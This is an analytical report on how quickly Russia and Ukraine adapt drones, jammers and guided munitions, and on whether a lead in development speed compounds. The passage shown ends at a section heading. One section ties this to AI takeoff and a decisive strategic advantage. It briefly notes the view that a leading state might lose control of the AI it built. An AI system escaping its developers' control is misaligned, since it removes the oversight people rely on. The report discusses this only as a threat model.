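# AI, weapons adaptation cycles and whether a lead in development speed compounds

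## What is a weapons adaptation cycle, and what is the claim about compounding leads?

A weapons adaptation cycle is the work an army does between noticing that a weapon or defence no longer works and having a changed one in use at the front. Every long war has such cycles. In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they became so short that soldiers and governments now treat their length as a military quantity, like the number of shells in store. The side that adapts faster may only keep a small lead, or its lead may grow steadily. Artificial intelligence can speed up some of the work, and might make a small lead grow.

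One cycle from 2024 shows how each side adapts to the other. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera, usually into a target. The pilot's commands and the video both travel by radio. According to *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026), Russian troops with portable jammers were bringing down large numbers of Ukrainian FPV drones before 2024 by cutting the command link. Small teams of Ukrainian programmers wrote new control software for the civilian electronics that crews already used, and in spring 2024 it spread widely enough that the jammers stopped bringing the drones down. Russian crews then began jamming the video signal instead, which still troubles Ukrainian pilots. Russian engineers also recovered the Ukrainian software and began learning to use it.

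Jamming the command link was a countermeasure, which is a device, tactic or software change that makes an enemy weapon less effective. A new weapon's exploitation window is the time between its first effective use and the arrival of a working countermeasure. The copying lag is the time the other side needs to reproduce an improvement.

The cycle has seven stages: notice, diagnose, design, test, produce, train and field. For example, a unit's drones might keep losing contact over one stretch of the front. The crews notice the losses and report them. Engineers diagnose the cause, which could be a new jammer or a bad batch of parts. They design a change to the radio link and test it. A factory or workshop produces the new version, instructors train crews on it, and units field it in numbers large enough to affect the fighting. The enemy then notices the change and starts its own cycle.

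The early stages can be slow even when the fix is within reach. *The invisible war in Ukraine being fought over radio waves* (Krolik, 2023) describes surveillance drones from the German firm Quantum Systems that had worked for months, then began crashing on their way home in late 2022. The firm learned of the problem from a stern letter from Ukraine's defence ministry and did not at first know the cause. Its engineers traced the crashes to Russian jamming of satellite navigation, wrote software to act as a second pilot, and gave crews a way to land the drones manually. The firm also set up a centre to monitor Russian electronic attacks so that it could learn of new problems before customers complained.

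A cycle can also stall in its later stages. Schwennesen and colleagues describe a Russian developer, Aleksandr Barashkov, who saw the need for a protected drone radio in 2023, before Ukraine had widely distributed its own, and built one that worked. Procurement officials ridiculed it, and the army kept using mass-produced drones with poorly configured civilian radios. Russia was early to design the radio but late to produce and field it, and cycle time includes every stage.

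Some Ukrainian units carry out several stages of the cycle in one place. A reporter for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) found a battalion with rooms for engineering, programming and testing, where soldiers modify drones when the Russians change frequencies. The length of a cycle depends on what one counts. Blais (2026), in *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn*, reports that a countermeasure takes six weeks on average to arrive, while Schwennesen and colleagues estimate that Ukraine's whole innovation loop takes about six months.

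### Jamming, deception and the cable that avoids both

Electronic warfare means jamming, deceiving or locating an enemy's radio, radar and satellite-navigation signals, and protecting one's own. *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, by Jack Watling and Noah Sylvia of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, divides it into surveillance, attack and defence. Surveillance finds and studies enemy signals, attack disrupts them, and defence protects troops from incoming weapons. The Kyiv Independent reports that the equipment ranges from pocket-sized devices to truck-mounted arrays.

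A drone may depend on a control link, which connects it to its pilot, and on satellite navigation such as GPS, which lets it work out its position from signals that satellites broadcast. A front-line pilot who knows the ground can fly without satellite navigation, and Ukrainian pilots mostly assume they will have to. This is harder when the drone is flying far beyond its crew's view.

The clearest definitions of jamming and deception come from civil aviation, which suffers from both near war zones. EASA, the European air-safety regulator, defines jamming in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) as interference that stops a receiver from locking onto satellite signals. Deception, usually called spoofing, means broadcasting counterfeit signals so that the receiver computes a false position. Ukraine planned to do this across the whole country to disrupt Russian drones,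 according to RUSI's *Ukraine will spoof GPS across the country to stop Russian drones*.

Airline crews generally recognise jamming at once because the system visibly stops working. Spoofing is harder to detect, and EASA rates it the greater safety risk for that reason. Deception can also slow an army's adaptation by lengthening the notice and diagnose stages, before engineers start on a fix. A jammed drone fails visibly, but when a deceived drone flies to the wrong place, its unit may spend a week blaming the pilot or the manufacturer.

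The kind of countermeasure a side needs also affects which stage of the cycle takes the most time. Watling and Sylvia point out that general-purpose radios, which software can set to many tasks, are reducing the need for purpose-built jammers. When a software update is enough, there is little to produce. Fibre-optic drones required a different kind of countermeasure, because the pilot controls them through a thin cable that unspools in flight and that radio jamming cannot affect. Mick Ryan, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that Ukrainian brigades then developed interceptor drones, cheap aircraft that destroy other drones in flight, and that the Russians changed how their drones flew and looked so that they would survive. The Russians adapted very quickly, and Russia's larger industry then spread the change.

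### Boyd's loop

The idea that the quicker side wins is older than drones. Its best-known earlier version comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot who spent much of his retirement developing a study of air combat into a general theory of conflict. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), a collection of briefings by Boyd, who died in 1997, describes a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, usually shortened to the OODA loop. In the orientation step, people make sense of what they have seen by drawing on experience, culture and new information.

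Boyd advised fighting at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better, getting inside the enemy's loop. In his original charts, reproduced by Slightly East of New (2010), a site about his work, he argued that this attacks the enemy's mind. The faster side looks unpredictable, and "confusion and disorder" follow because the enemy can no longer form a picture that fits events.

A development cycle produces a changed weapon, which works whether or not the enemy is confused and keeps working until someone finds a counter to it. Confusion tends to pass when the engagement ends, but a better radio stays in production, and the next design can build on it. This raises the question of whether a lead in development compounds. An enemy can also take a radio from a wreck and copy it, which is a risk that a quick-thinking pilot does not face.

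The seven-stage weapons adaptation cycle is still related to Boyd's OODA loop. His diagram labels the decision a hypothesis and the action a test, which is close to how an engineer works. But manufacturers use a separate loop, plan-do-check-act, to improve products and processes, and Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* argues that the two "do different jobs". The weapons adaptation cycle is closer to plan-do-check-act than to OODA. Boyd cared about slowness in weapons development as well as in combat, and complained about American weapons that took more than twenty years to acquire. He would probably have disliked the slogan "the shorter OODA loop always wins", which INFORMS (2010) calls an over-simplification of his work.

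Something like the slogan has nonetheless reached policy. In January 2026 the US Department of War (2026) issued an artificial intelligence strategy that opens by distinguishing AI-enabled warfare from AI-enabled capability development, which is roughly the distinction between the battle loop and the development loop. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes a passage from the strategy memo stating that "speed wins" and that officials should treat cycle time and adoption rates "as decisive variables in the AI era". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* describes the strategy as resting on the premise that "the side that learns and fields the fastest wins".

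### Three things people call a lead

Much of the argument about speed goes wrong because "ahead" can mean three things. Suppose six in ten of one side's drones reach their targets and only four in ten of the other's do. The capability gap is the difference between what the two sides' weapons can do at that moment, which here is two drones in ten, or a ratio of 1.5. If the weaker side will need four months to reach six in ten, the stronger side has a clock-time lead of four months. If the stronger side completes an adaptation cycle in six weeks and the weaker side takes twelve, the stronger side also has a shorter cycle time.

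The side with the worse drones may have the shorter cycle and be catching up. Cycle time alone does not show which side is ahead or how much each cycle improves the weapon. How much a four-month lead matters depends on how much weapons change in that time.

Oleksiy Honcharuk advised the first commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, the separate drone branch of its military. In *Winning Time* (2026), he argues that the decisive contest is over the exploitation window, the interval between a new capability's arrival at the front and the point at which the enemy has a working countermeasure. In his account, a unit that updates every six weeks wins time against one that updates once a year, and sets the terms of each exchange for as long as the gap lasts. This advantage does not cancel the slower side's firepower, because that side "can still pay in mass, as Russia does".

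A lead compounds only when being ahead makes the leader improve faster, and nothing described so far meets that condition. If one side simply improves faster than the other, and nobody copies or counters anything, the capability gap will still grow, just as the distance grows between a fast car and a slow one that each hold a steady speed.

### The compounding claim, link by link

The strong form of the claim comes from the debate about AI research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set it out as part of what they call the dominance doctrine, a view they describe without adopting. Once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, the argument goes, the leader's better systems build still better ones, and any gap "could only grow over time". Even a small lead at that threshold becomes insurmountable, and the leader then turns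 it into weapons. For a contest in weapons development, the claim breaks into five links:

1. AI shortens adaptation cycles. The measure is the whole time from notice to field, since a designer who finishes in an afternoon gains little if the factory needs three months.
2. Shorter cycles produce better weapons. More frequent changes have to show up as more effect for the same money or losses, and not just as more versions.
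3. The enemy does not copy or counter the improvement in time. The copying lag and the exploitation window are the things to measure.
4. The gap feeds further speed. The leader's next cycle has to be shorter, or its next improvement larger, because of the lead it already holds.
5. The gap becomes large enough to decide a war.

Quantum's fix put AI inside the drone. This improved the drone but does not establish the first link, because it leaves open whether AI made the engineers faster. Schwennesen and colleagues give a more direct, though modest, example in which operators and technicians at the front use AI language tools to sort out configuration problems.

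There is at least suggestive evidence for the second link. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, credits Ukrainian innovation with reversing recent Russian gains, citing longer-range systems, greater autonomy against jamming and success in the Black Sea. This supports the view that innovation helped, but it is harder to tell whether the cause was short adaptation cycles or good ideas and money.

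The third link already looks weak in this war. At the start of summer 2026, nearly half of Russia's new jet-powered attack drones were getting past Ukrainian defences. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reports that within a few months Ukraine was stopping about 77 percent of them, which means the share getting through had roughly halved. Millions of people were more exposed in the meantime, and some drones still got through, but an advantage that shrinks this quickly leaves little time to build on it.

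The claim that a lead compounds depends mostly on the fourth link, which does not automatically hold in a drone war. A better radio does not by itself help anyone design the next one. It might help indirectly if the side whose drones survive collects more combat data or loses fewer of its engineers and workshops. The link is more direct in AI research, because an AI system can do some of the work of developing its successor.

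If each link is 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about one in three. But the fifth link could hold without the fourth, because a single advantage that never compounds might decide a war if it arrives at the right moment and the other side has no time to respond.

### Why this matters for AI takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, whether gradually or abruptly. A decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a lead in technology and other areas large enough to allow world domination. Even a gradual takeoff that rivals see coming can still lead to a sudden one-sided victory, because the balance of power depends on the gap between the sides, and outcomes in war do not change in proportion to that gap. For example, suppose an air defence can shoot down twenty drones an hour,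 and an attacker starts by sending five an hour and adds one more each week. Nothing gets through for fifteen weeks, but after that every extra drone does, so the attacker's steady progress changes the defender's position abruptly. If AI also speeds up development, a lead of the same few months may mean a larger difference in weapons.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Amadori and colleagues, thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI progress becomes explosive. The people Amadori and colleagues group under an extinction doctrine expect similarly fast progress but doubt that the leader would stay in control of what it had built. If it lost control, winning the race would not help. Those grouped under a replacement doctrine reject the fifth link. They expect AI to take over much human work without giving any one country a military technology that lets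 it prevail over all the others.

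## How fast do weapons and countermeasures change in the Russia–Ukraine war?

Published estimates of cycle time in this war range from a few hours to about six months, largely because people time different things. Some estimates cover how long a new weapon stays effective before the enemy counters it, others the interval between one version of a drone and the next, and a few only the time an office needs to approve a purchase. A programmer may be able to change the settings on one crew's drones in an afternoon, but getting the same change to every brigade along a front of some 700 miles takes much longer.

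*The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Andriy Zagorodnyuk, 2026) says that technological competition now defines the war more than territorial gains do. Very few people have published measurements of this competition. The best data are on Western guided munitions, because Ukraine's military command tracked their hit rates and shared the results with its suppliers in the hope of getting fixes.

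### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers itself to its target by GPS. Destroying one target may take many ordinary shells, and Ukrainian crews hoped to do it with a single Excalibur. The published accounts agree that the shell worked very well until Russian jamming made it nearly useless, but they differ on how long this took.

The shortest time comes from Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, who argued before a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee on 13 March 2024 that the Pentagon should update its software faster. In his written testimony, *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* (2024), he put the shell's efficiency at 70 percent when Ukraine first used it and 6 percent after six weeks. At the hearing, he told a congressman that the fall took "a few months", according to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's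 *Too Critical to Fail* (2024). He also wrote that a radio in Ukraine lasted about three months before someone had to reprogram or replace it, but said about three weeks at the hearing.

A footnote in the written statement credits the Ukrainian examples to Jack Watling. The paper he and Sylvia published with RUSI the following January gives the same figures of 70 and 6 percent, but it dates the low point to August 2023 and doesn't mention a six-week period. According to the paper, the early misses happened largely because soldiers calling for fire had reported the wrong coordinates, while the shell itself had been working almost perfectly.

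The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War* reports that Ukraine received its first Excaliburs in March 2022 and that they suddenly began to miss a year later. *Electronic warfare* (August 2023) also dates the change to March 2023 and reports that weeks then went by without a hit. Based on these dates, the exploitation window lasted about a year, and the whole fall from 70 to 6 percent took up to seventeen months.

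The largest dataset comes from Ukrainian military reports that The New York Times saw. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* summarises the newspaper's account. The data cover nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023 on the Kherson, Kharkiv and Bakhmut fronts. Confirmed hits fell from 55 percent in January to 7 percent in July and 6 percent in August. The 55 percent figure is consistent with the 70 percent figure because it describes a later month and counts only confirmed hits.

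The Washington Post obtained confidential Ukrainian assessments in which the share of shells that hit their targets similarly fell, from more than half in early 2023 to less than a tenth several months later. The assessors relied on direct visual observation, and they cautioned that the true success rate was unclear because crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and many landed unobserved. If crews had fired only fifty shells in August, for example, three confirmed hits would give a rate of 6 percent, and two more sightings would raise it to 10 percent.

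The cost figures are another reason to treat the percentages as approximate. Online.UA reports that the cost of a hit rose from $300,000 in January to $1.9 million in August. If the cost of each shell stayed the same, a fall in the hit rate from 55 to 6 percent should have raised the cost of a hit about ninefold, but it rose only about sixfold. The costs and the percentages probably come from slightly different counts.

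Patt's six-week figure could still be right for how quickly Excalibur shells went from reliable to useless on a particular stretch of front once Russian jammers covered it. The published monthly figures neither rule out nor confirm such a collapse in the spring of 2023. But six weeks is too short, by most of a year, as a measure of how long Excalibur worked after Ukraine first used it. The Ukrainian data are much better evidence of a large fall during 2023, though they cannot date the start of the shell's decline because they begin nine months after it arrived.

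Ukraine noticed and diagnosed the fault in its Excalibur shells in 2023, but it did not own the design and never completed an adaptation cycle. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Kyiv had reported the problem to Washington and got no response. Crews largely stopped using the shell, partly because it needed time-consuming calculations and programming before each shot, and the United States later stopped sending it.

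Jamming may not be the whole explanation. Guided shells from other Western countries, including some that did not use GPS, also became less effective, and The Washington Post could not establish why.

### Guided bombs and the jammers already in place

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is an American kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one. According to the Washington Post, Ukraine introduced these bombs in February 2023, to Russia's surprise, but their success rate dropped within weeks. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved versions in May. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its low in July, although it stayed above 60 percent for much of the year. The improved versions therefore arrived about three months after the first bombs, and Russia took about two more months to reduce their effect.

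Public statements were a poor guide to these events. In March a Ukrainian air force spokesperson praised the bombs' accuracy and asked for more. A month later, leaked American documents showed concern that jamming was making some of the bombs miss, according to RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*.

Excalibur had worked for about a year but JDAM for only a few weeks, probably because much of Russia's jamming equipment was already in place when JDAM arrived, rather than because Russian engineers had become much faster. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russia's advantage in electronic warfare had only a minor effect at the start of the invasion. When the front stopped moving, Russia could place large numbers of jammers where they mattered most, eventually about one large system every 10 kilometres. An exploitation window can therefore be short because the enemy already has the countermeasure and does not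 need to develop one.

Ukraine received the GBU-39, a small American guided bomb, in November 2023, and nearly 90 percent of those dropped hit their targets, according to assessments the command finished by April 2024. A ground-launched version did badly from the start, and Ukrainian officials said the Americans were still adjusting it. Experts took William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, to be describing this version when he said of soldiers, "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside." If a manufacturer takes three months to correct a weapon, soldiers may no longer be willing to test it.

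### Drones and radios

Patt also says in a written statement that a new weapon has about two weeks at peak efficiency before countermeasures emerge. Even if a countermeasure appears in one place after two weeks, the weapon can stay useful nearly everywhere else for months.

Electronic-warfare specialists at the Association of Old Crows' 2023 conference gave a somewhat longer interval of about two months. Breaking Defense's *‘They’re also learning’* (2023) quotes Air Commodore Blythe Crawford, who ran the Royal Air Force's Air and Space Warfare Centre, as saying that a team has eight weeks after issuing version 1.1 before it must issue version 1.2. Iaroslav Kalinin, a Ukrainian reserve officer and technology entrepreneur, told the audience that whatever he showed them would be obsolete within two months. Both figures are rules of thumb rather than counts of actual changes, and they measure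 different things, since Crawford was describing how often engineers must change a product and Kalinin how long one stays current.

Estimates from 2025 overlap with theirs. That summer, Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, concluded that both sides were developing drones and defences on cycles of two weeks to three months. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, thought a few months was typical and a few weeks possible, for instance when the Russians experimented with radio frequencies. Both estimates appear in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. The article first gives the cycle as "just a few weeks", but later says the war's technology evolves twelve times faster than an American cycle of three or four years, which works out at three or four months.

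For 2026, Blais reports an average of six weeks for countermeasures, and Schwennesen and colleagues give six months for Ukraine's whole innovation loop. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on 38 interviews, describes innovation cycles "measured in weeks". These figures do not show that cycles have become shorter since 2023. Crawford's figure of eight weeks falls well within Bendett's range from two years later, and the figures differ more by what is timed than by year.

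The CEPA article also describes how Russian forces began sending armoured vehicles forward under thick fog in October 2025. The fog blinded the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones, and in early November the Russians broke through Ukrainian lines around Pokrovsk this way. Ukraine then fitted thermal cameras, which detect heat, to a significant share of its small drones. The Institute for the Study of War, which maps the front, found that average Russian gains peaked at about 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the year.

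If the cameras were the reason the tactic stopped working, Ukraine countered it roughly two months after its first successful use. Russian casualties were very heavy that December, which may also have slowed the advance. Thermal cameras already existed, so Ukraine had little to design. Most of the work must have been buying the cameras, fitting them and getting them to crews.

A change in radio frequencies can take days or years, depending on whether one crew makes it or it spreads across the whole front. In a written question after the congressional hearing, Representative Mike Gallagher wrote that updating software-based systems in Ukraine takes hours or days. Molloy describes a much slower change across the front, where FPV drones mostly used two radio bands in 2023 and a far wider range by 2025. Each time the range widens, the other side has to build and distribute more jammers, and Molloy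 finds that jamming along the front still has gaps.

The Kyiv Independent reports that before 2022 Ukrainian manufacturers of antennas and jammers waited two to four years for defence ministry certification and orders, and that the procedure now takes a few months.

| Kind of change | Reported time | What the time covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and radio frequencies | Hours or days | One update to a software-based system | Gallagher, in the House Armed Services Committee record |
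| Software and radio frequencies | Three weeks or three months | Life of a radio before reprogramming or replacement | Patt, speaking and in writing |
| Antennas and jammers | About eight weeks | Interval between versions of drone and anti-drone technology generally | Crawford, in Breaking Defense |
| Antennas and jammers | A few months, formerly two to four years | Ukrainian certification and orders | The Kyiv Independent |
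| New airframes | About two months | Time before a drone type is out of date | Kalinin, in Breaking Defense |
| New airframes | Two weeks to three months | Development of new drones and defences | Bendett, in CEPA |
| Imported precision munitions | About a year | Excalibur's arrival to its first sudden failures | The Kyiv Independent |
| Imported precision munitions | Weeks, then about three months | JDAM's arrival to its first decline, and to the improved version | The Washington Post |

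None of these figures measures the time from the start of a new aircraft's design to its mass use. A team working on several models at once might release one every two months and still spend a year on each.

### How Ukraine organises rapid adaptation

Much of Ukraine's speed comes from letting the people who notice a problem try to solve it. Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, then Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, told the 2023 conference that the army gave junior officers a good deal of authority after its defeats of 2014, and that soldiers no longer wait for a general at headquarters to decide. The front-line workshops are part of this delegation of authority.

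Patt gives the only figures for how much a unit gains from having its own programmers. He told Congress that Ukrainian units with their own programmers have about 50 percent efficiency with their drones, while units that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20 percent. He did not define efficiency. Good units tend to attract programmers, and they probably also have better pilots and commanders, so some of the difference would remain if every unit had the same software. Even if programmers account for only half of the gap, that would be a large gain from a few people.

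When a unit cannot make the change itself, it can often go straight to the manufacturer. The manufacturer hears within days what failed and where, and can send a revised version to the same unit for trial without waiting for an official to turn the complaint into a specification and invite bids. Kirichenko considers close communication between developers and front-line soldiers the way to stay ahead.

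Decentralised buying helps Ukraine adapt quickly. Defense One (2025) reports that Ukraine opened web exchanges where front-line commanders obtain drones directly from manufacturers, and that the government says delivery can take as little as five days from the order. Brave1, the government's defence-technology programme, runs one such marketplace, gives developers grants and helps them arrange tests with the military. The five-day figure applies only to existing models, but it matters for adaptation because a commander can drop a failing model and order a rival's the same week, so manufacturers quickly learn what still works.

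Ukraine had seven companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, according to Molloy. Non-governmental groups and citizens also donated $2.5 billion worth of drones from 2024, according to Defense One. Andriy Znaichenko, director of the electronic-warfare company Kvertus, told The Kyiv Independent that volunteers ordered most of its first few dozen anti-drone rifles, and that output later grew to thousands, mostly under government contracts.

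Ukraine's system has its own delays. Hundreds of companies produce hundreds of designs, each with its own parts and quirks, and Molloy reports that the industry has begun to standardise to avoid a "zoo of drones". Manufacturers lack radio engineers and need Chinese components, for which they often compete with Russian buyers. The Kyiv Independent reported that, at the time, a Ukrainian company could import a finished Chinese anti-drone rifle tax-free but often paid tax on the components to build a better one.

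A new drone also needs a trained pilot. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes how Ukraine expanded drone warfare in 2024 by combining mass production with a very large effort to train pilots and build command infrastructure at the front. This work takes many months and rarely appears in stories about two-week fixes.

### How Russia organises it

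Crawford called the war "a battle of innovation models", with Ukraine working from the bottom up and Russia mobilising its industry from the top down. The Kyiv Independent reports that mass production in Russia comes mainly from the state's military-industrial complex and associated firms. An inventor outside that system may wait a long time, as Barashkov did with his radio. But once the state has chosen a design, it can order very large numbers and send them to the whole army.

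Electronic warfare suits this arrangement because Russia had prepared for it, with a separate electronic-warfare branch since 1991 and heavy investment in new equipment since 2009. Anatoliy Khrapchynsky, an executive at a rival Ukrainian manufacturer, considers the equipment overrated but concedes that the Russians have more of it.

Jeff Fischer, a former US Air Force electronic-warfare officer, told the 2023 conference that Russian systems had performed magnificently on American test ranges, where well-trained crews had good technical support. Tired, under-trained Russian crews got much less out of them in the field. Fischer thought the crews were improving because they were learning from the fighting. Some of Russia's adaptation in 2023 may therefore have happened in the training stage, without any new device.

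Russia's defence ministry set up the Rubicon drone centre in 2024. The centre combines combat units with training and development, so it can try out a method and teach it elsewhere. Rubicon and similar units hunt Ukrainian drone operators and electronic-warfare systems, according to a Forces News summary of a 2026 RUSI study. Watling saw the same pattern along the front in 2025, with Russian forces systematically locating and striking pilots, radars and command posts to push drone crews farther back.

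By killing drone pilots and forcing workshops to move back, Rubicon may slow Ukraine's adaptation as well as reduce the number of drones in the air. An experienced pilot is often the first to notice that something has changed and one of the few people who can describe it usefully to an engineer. If Russia kills that pilot or drives the workshop twenty kilometres back, Ukraine's next adaptation cycle is likely to take longer, even if Russia's own gets no shorter.

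An army can adapt its drone tactics quickly but its treatment of infantry extremely slowly. Watling reports that Russia has copied Ukrainian drone tactics, reducing the advantage Ukraine gets from its drones. Russia has adapted much less well elsewhere. Watling finds that it increasingly depends on infantry to advance, but under-trains its soldiers and treats their lives with casual disregard, so units accumulate little experience.

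### Why cycle time is hard to measure

Reports of changes within "weeks" often leave unclear whether one battalion patched its equipment or the change spread across the front. Someone who spends three days with a good drone unit will see quick fixes, because such units are good at them, while a nearby brigade may still be flying last winter's version.

Average adaptation times also come out too short because they count only completed fixes, which leaves out the hardest problems. Ukraine had no working fix for Excalibur in 2023, for example, and jamming of FPV video remains a problem.

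Many of the people who give figures have a reason to prefer a particular answer. Khrapchynsky and Znaichenko sell electronic-warfare equipment, and customers will buy more if they believe last season's equipment is obsolete. Robert Brull, chief executive of FibreCoat, argued in The Kyiv Independent in summer 2026 that every drone innovation by one side prompts one from the other. This may be true, but it would also give suppliers steady demand for new products. Patt and the other witnesses in Congress wanted faster approval of military software, and short Ukrainian cycles helped their case. Ukrainian officials spoke to The Washington Post hoping to draw attention to their army's needs. A senior American official, who denied that bureaucracy had slowed the response, claimed that fixes sometimes took hours or days but gave no examples.

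These people also know the subject better than almost anyone else, and some of their lives depend on getting the answer right. Their interest is a reason to ask for dates and counts, which most did not provide.

The figures of two weeks for a new weapon and three months for a radio appear in several places but are a single estimate. Patt gave them, crediting Watling for his examples, and Online.UA's summary of The New York Times report repeated them. Readers who see the repeated figures may not learn that Patt gave three weeks for the radio on the same day.

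A proper measurement would need at least three dates for each change: when crews first reported unusual losses, when somebody had a working fix, and when half the affected units were using it. It would also need to include unsolved problems. The two armies may well keep such records, but neither appears to have published them.

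## Has the side that adapts faster pulled steadily ahead?

Neither side has pulled steadily ahead in the drone war between Russia and Ukraine. The lead has changed hands several times since 2022, and most advantages have shrunk within months of their first large-scale use. Russia's ballistic missiles are the main exception, because Ukraine has struggled to stop them throughout the war.

If leads compound, one side's advantage should grow each round. For example, an air defence that lets through 20 of every 100 attacking drones one winter might let through 10 by spring and 5 by summer, because each success would help it prepare the next. If instead the attacker keeps finding countermeasures, the share of drones that get through should rise and fall within a range over the years.

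Ukraine's real figures look more like the second pattern. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026, so the share getting through halved, from about 20 in every 100 to 10. By October it was about 25 in every 100, according to monthly totals in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*. For the week to 4 December it was about 18, according to *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 900 реактивних «Шахедів»*, from the state news agency Ukrinform. These counts do not all treat decoys in the same way, so small differences between them mean little, but the share getting through would not have risen from 10 to 25 in every 100 if the defender had a compounding lead.

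### Small drones at the front

Ukraine led first in small drones. Chatham House's commentary *What Ukraine can teach Europe and the world about innovation* (2025) credits this lead to start-ups, engineers and volunteers who built drones from commercial parts for as little as $300 to $1,000 each. Russian forces then learned from Ukraine's tactics and mass-produced first-person-view (FPV) drones. Russian jammers brought down many Ukrainian FPV drones until new Ukrainian control software made those jammers ineffective in spring 2024. The advantage therefore passed from Ukraine to Russia and partly back in little more than two years.

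Russia made the next big change when it became the first to use FPV drones guided by fibre-optic cable, according to *Russian Drone Warfare* (2025), a study published by Carleton University in Canada. The jammers both armies had spent two years buying did not work against these drones. Ukraine adopted fibre-optic drones too, and by June 2026 it was also hanging nets along important supply roads to catch incoming drones. Copying the drones ended Russia's lead but did not protect Ukrainian soldiers from the Russian ones, so both armies ended up more exposed than before.

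Russia also caught up in how it organised its drone crews. Robert Tollast, a research fellow at RUSI, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that Ukraine's small, semi-autonomous units had been highly effective when Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own. According to his comments in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025), Moscow then made a huge effort to learn from Ukraine. Delegating authority to small units had been a strength for Ukraine in 2023 but was no longer enough by late 2025, and he thought Kyiv needed a clear, centralised plan against Rubicon, the Russian drone organisation that hunts Ukrainian pilots.

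The momentum changed again in early 2026. Michael Horowitz, Erin Dumbacher and Lauren Kahn reported for the Council on Foreign Relations in June that Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February and kept gaining ground through the spring. This reversed a year of Russian advances, but the area was small compared with the roughly one fifth of Ukraine that Russia occupied. They attribute the gains largely to the number of drones Ukraine could now use and to precise strikes 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, and do not credit any single new weapon.

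Part of their account resembles compounding. Ukrainian drones struck Russian radars and electronic-warfare sites, which let later drones fly deeper into Russian-held territory. But this effect lasts only until Russia replaces or moves the equipment, and it makes attacks more successful without making Ukraine's engineers any faster. They also described the front as still fluid.

### Attack drones and interceptors

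The contest between Russian drones and air defences over Ukraine's cities has clearer dates and much better numbers. Russia received its first Iranian Shahed attack drones in August 2022 and used them in Ukraine a month later, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Shahed is a propeller-driven aircraft that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. Russia now builds its own versions under the name Geran. They are cheap, and an air-defence missile can cost far more than the drone it shoots down.

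Ukraine took years to field interceptor drones as a cheap defence against Shaheds. According to Tollast's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, published by RUSI in November 2026, Ukrainians began adapting FPV technology to intercept drones in about 2024. The first recorded kill came in May 2025, seven months after a test of the Sting, one of the best-known models, and two years and eight months after the first Shahed attacks. Guns, missiles and jamming had brought down many Shaheds in the meantime, but by March 2025 Russia was launching 1,000 Gerans a week, plus decoys.

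Russia kept changing the Geran while Ukraine worked on interceptors. It varied the drones' altitude, sent cheap decoys with them and fitted some of the Gerans with rear-facing cameras so they could avoid pursuers. In September 2025 interceptors destroyed 150 of the roughly 800 drones in a single attack. That was impressive for a weapon that had made its first kill only four months earlier, but Ukraine's overall interception rate still fell during 2025.

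Ukraine had the advantage in spring 2026. In *A war of drones*, written for the Ukrainian outlet Texty, Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) analysed weekly launches and interceptions. They found that interceptors had proved effective in combat in 2025 but began to work at scale only in 2026. Interceptor flights rose by nearly 55 percent between February and March, and by May interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types. Ukraine shot down a high share of the 2,500 drones Russia launched between 11 and 17 May, and Russian launches then fell noticeably.

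Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the interception rate for strike drones had doubled in early 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The rate began the year near 80 percent, so it cannot have doubled. He may have meant that interceptors were shooting down twice as many drones, or that the share getting through had halved. In June the Atlantic Council called Ukraine's edge temporary, and events proved it right within weeks.

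### The jet-powered drones

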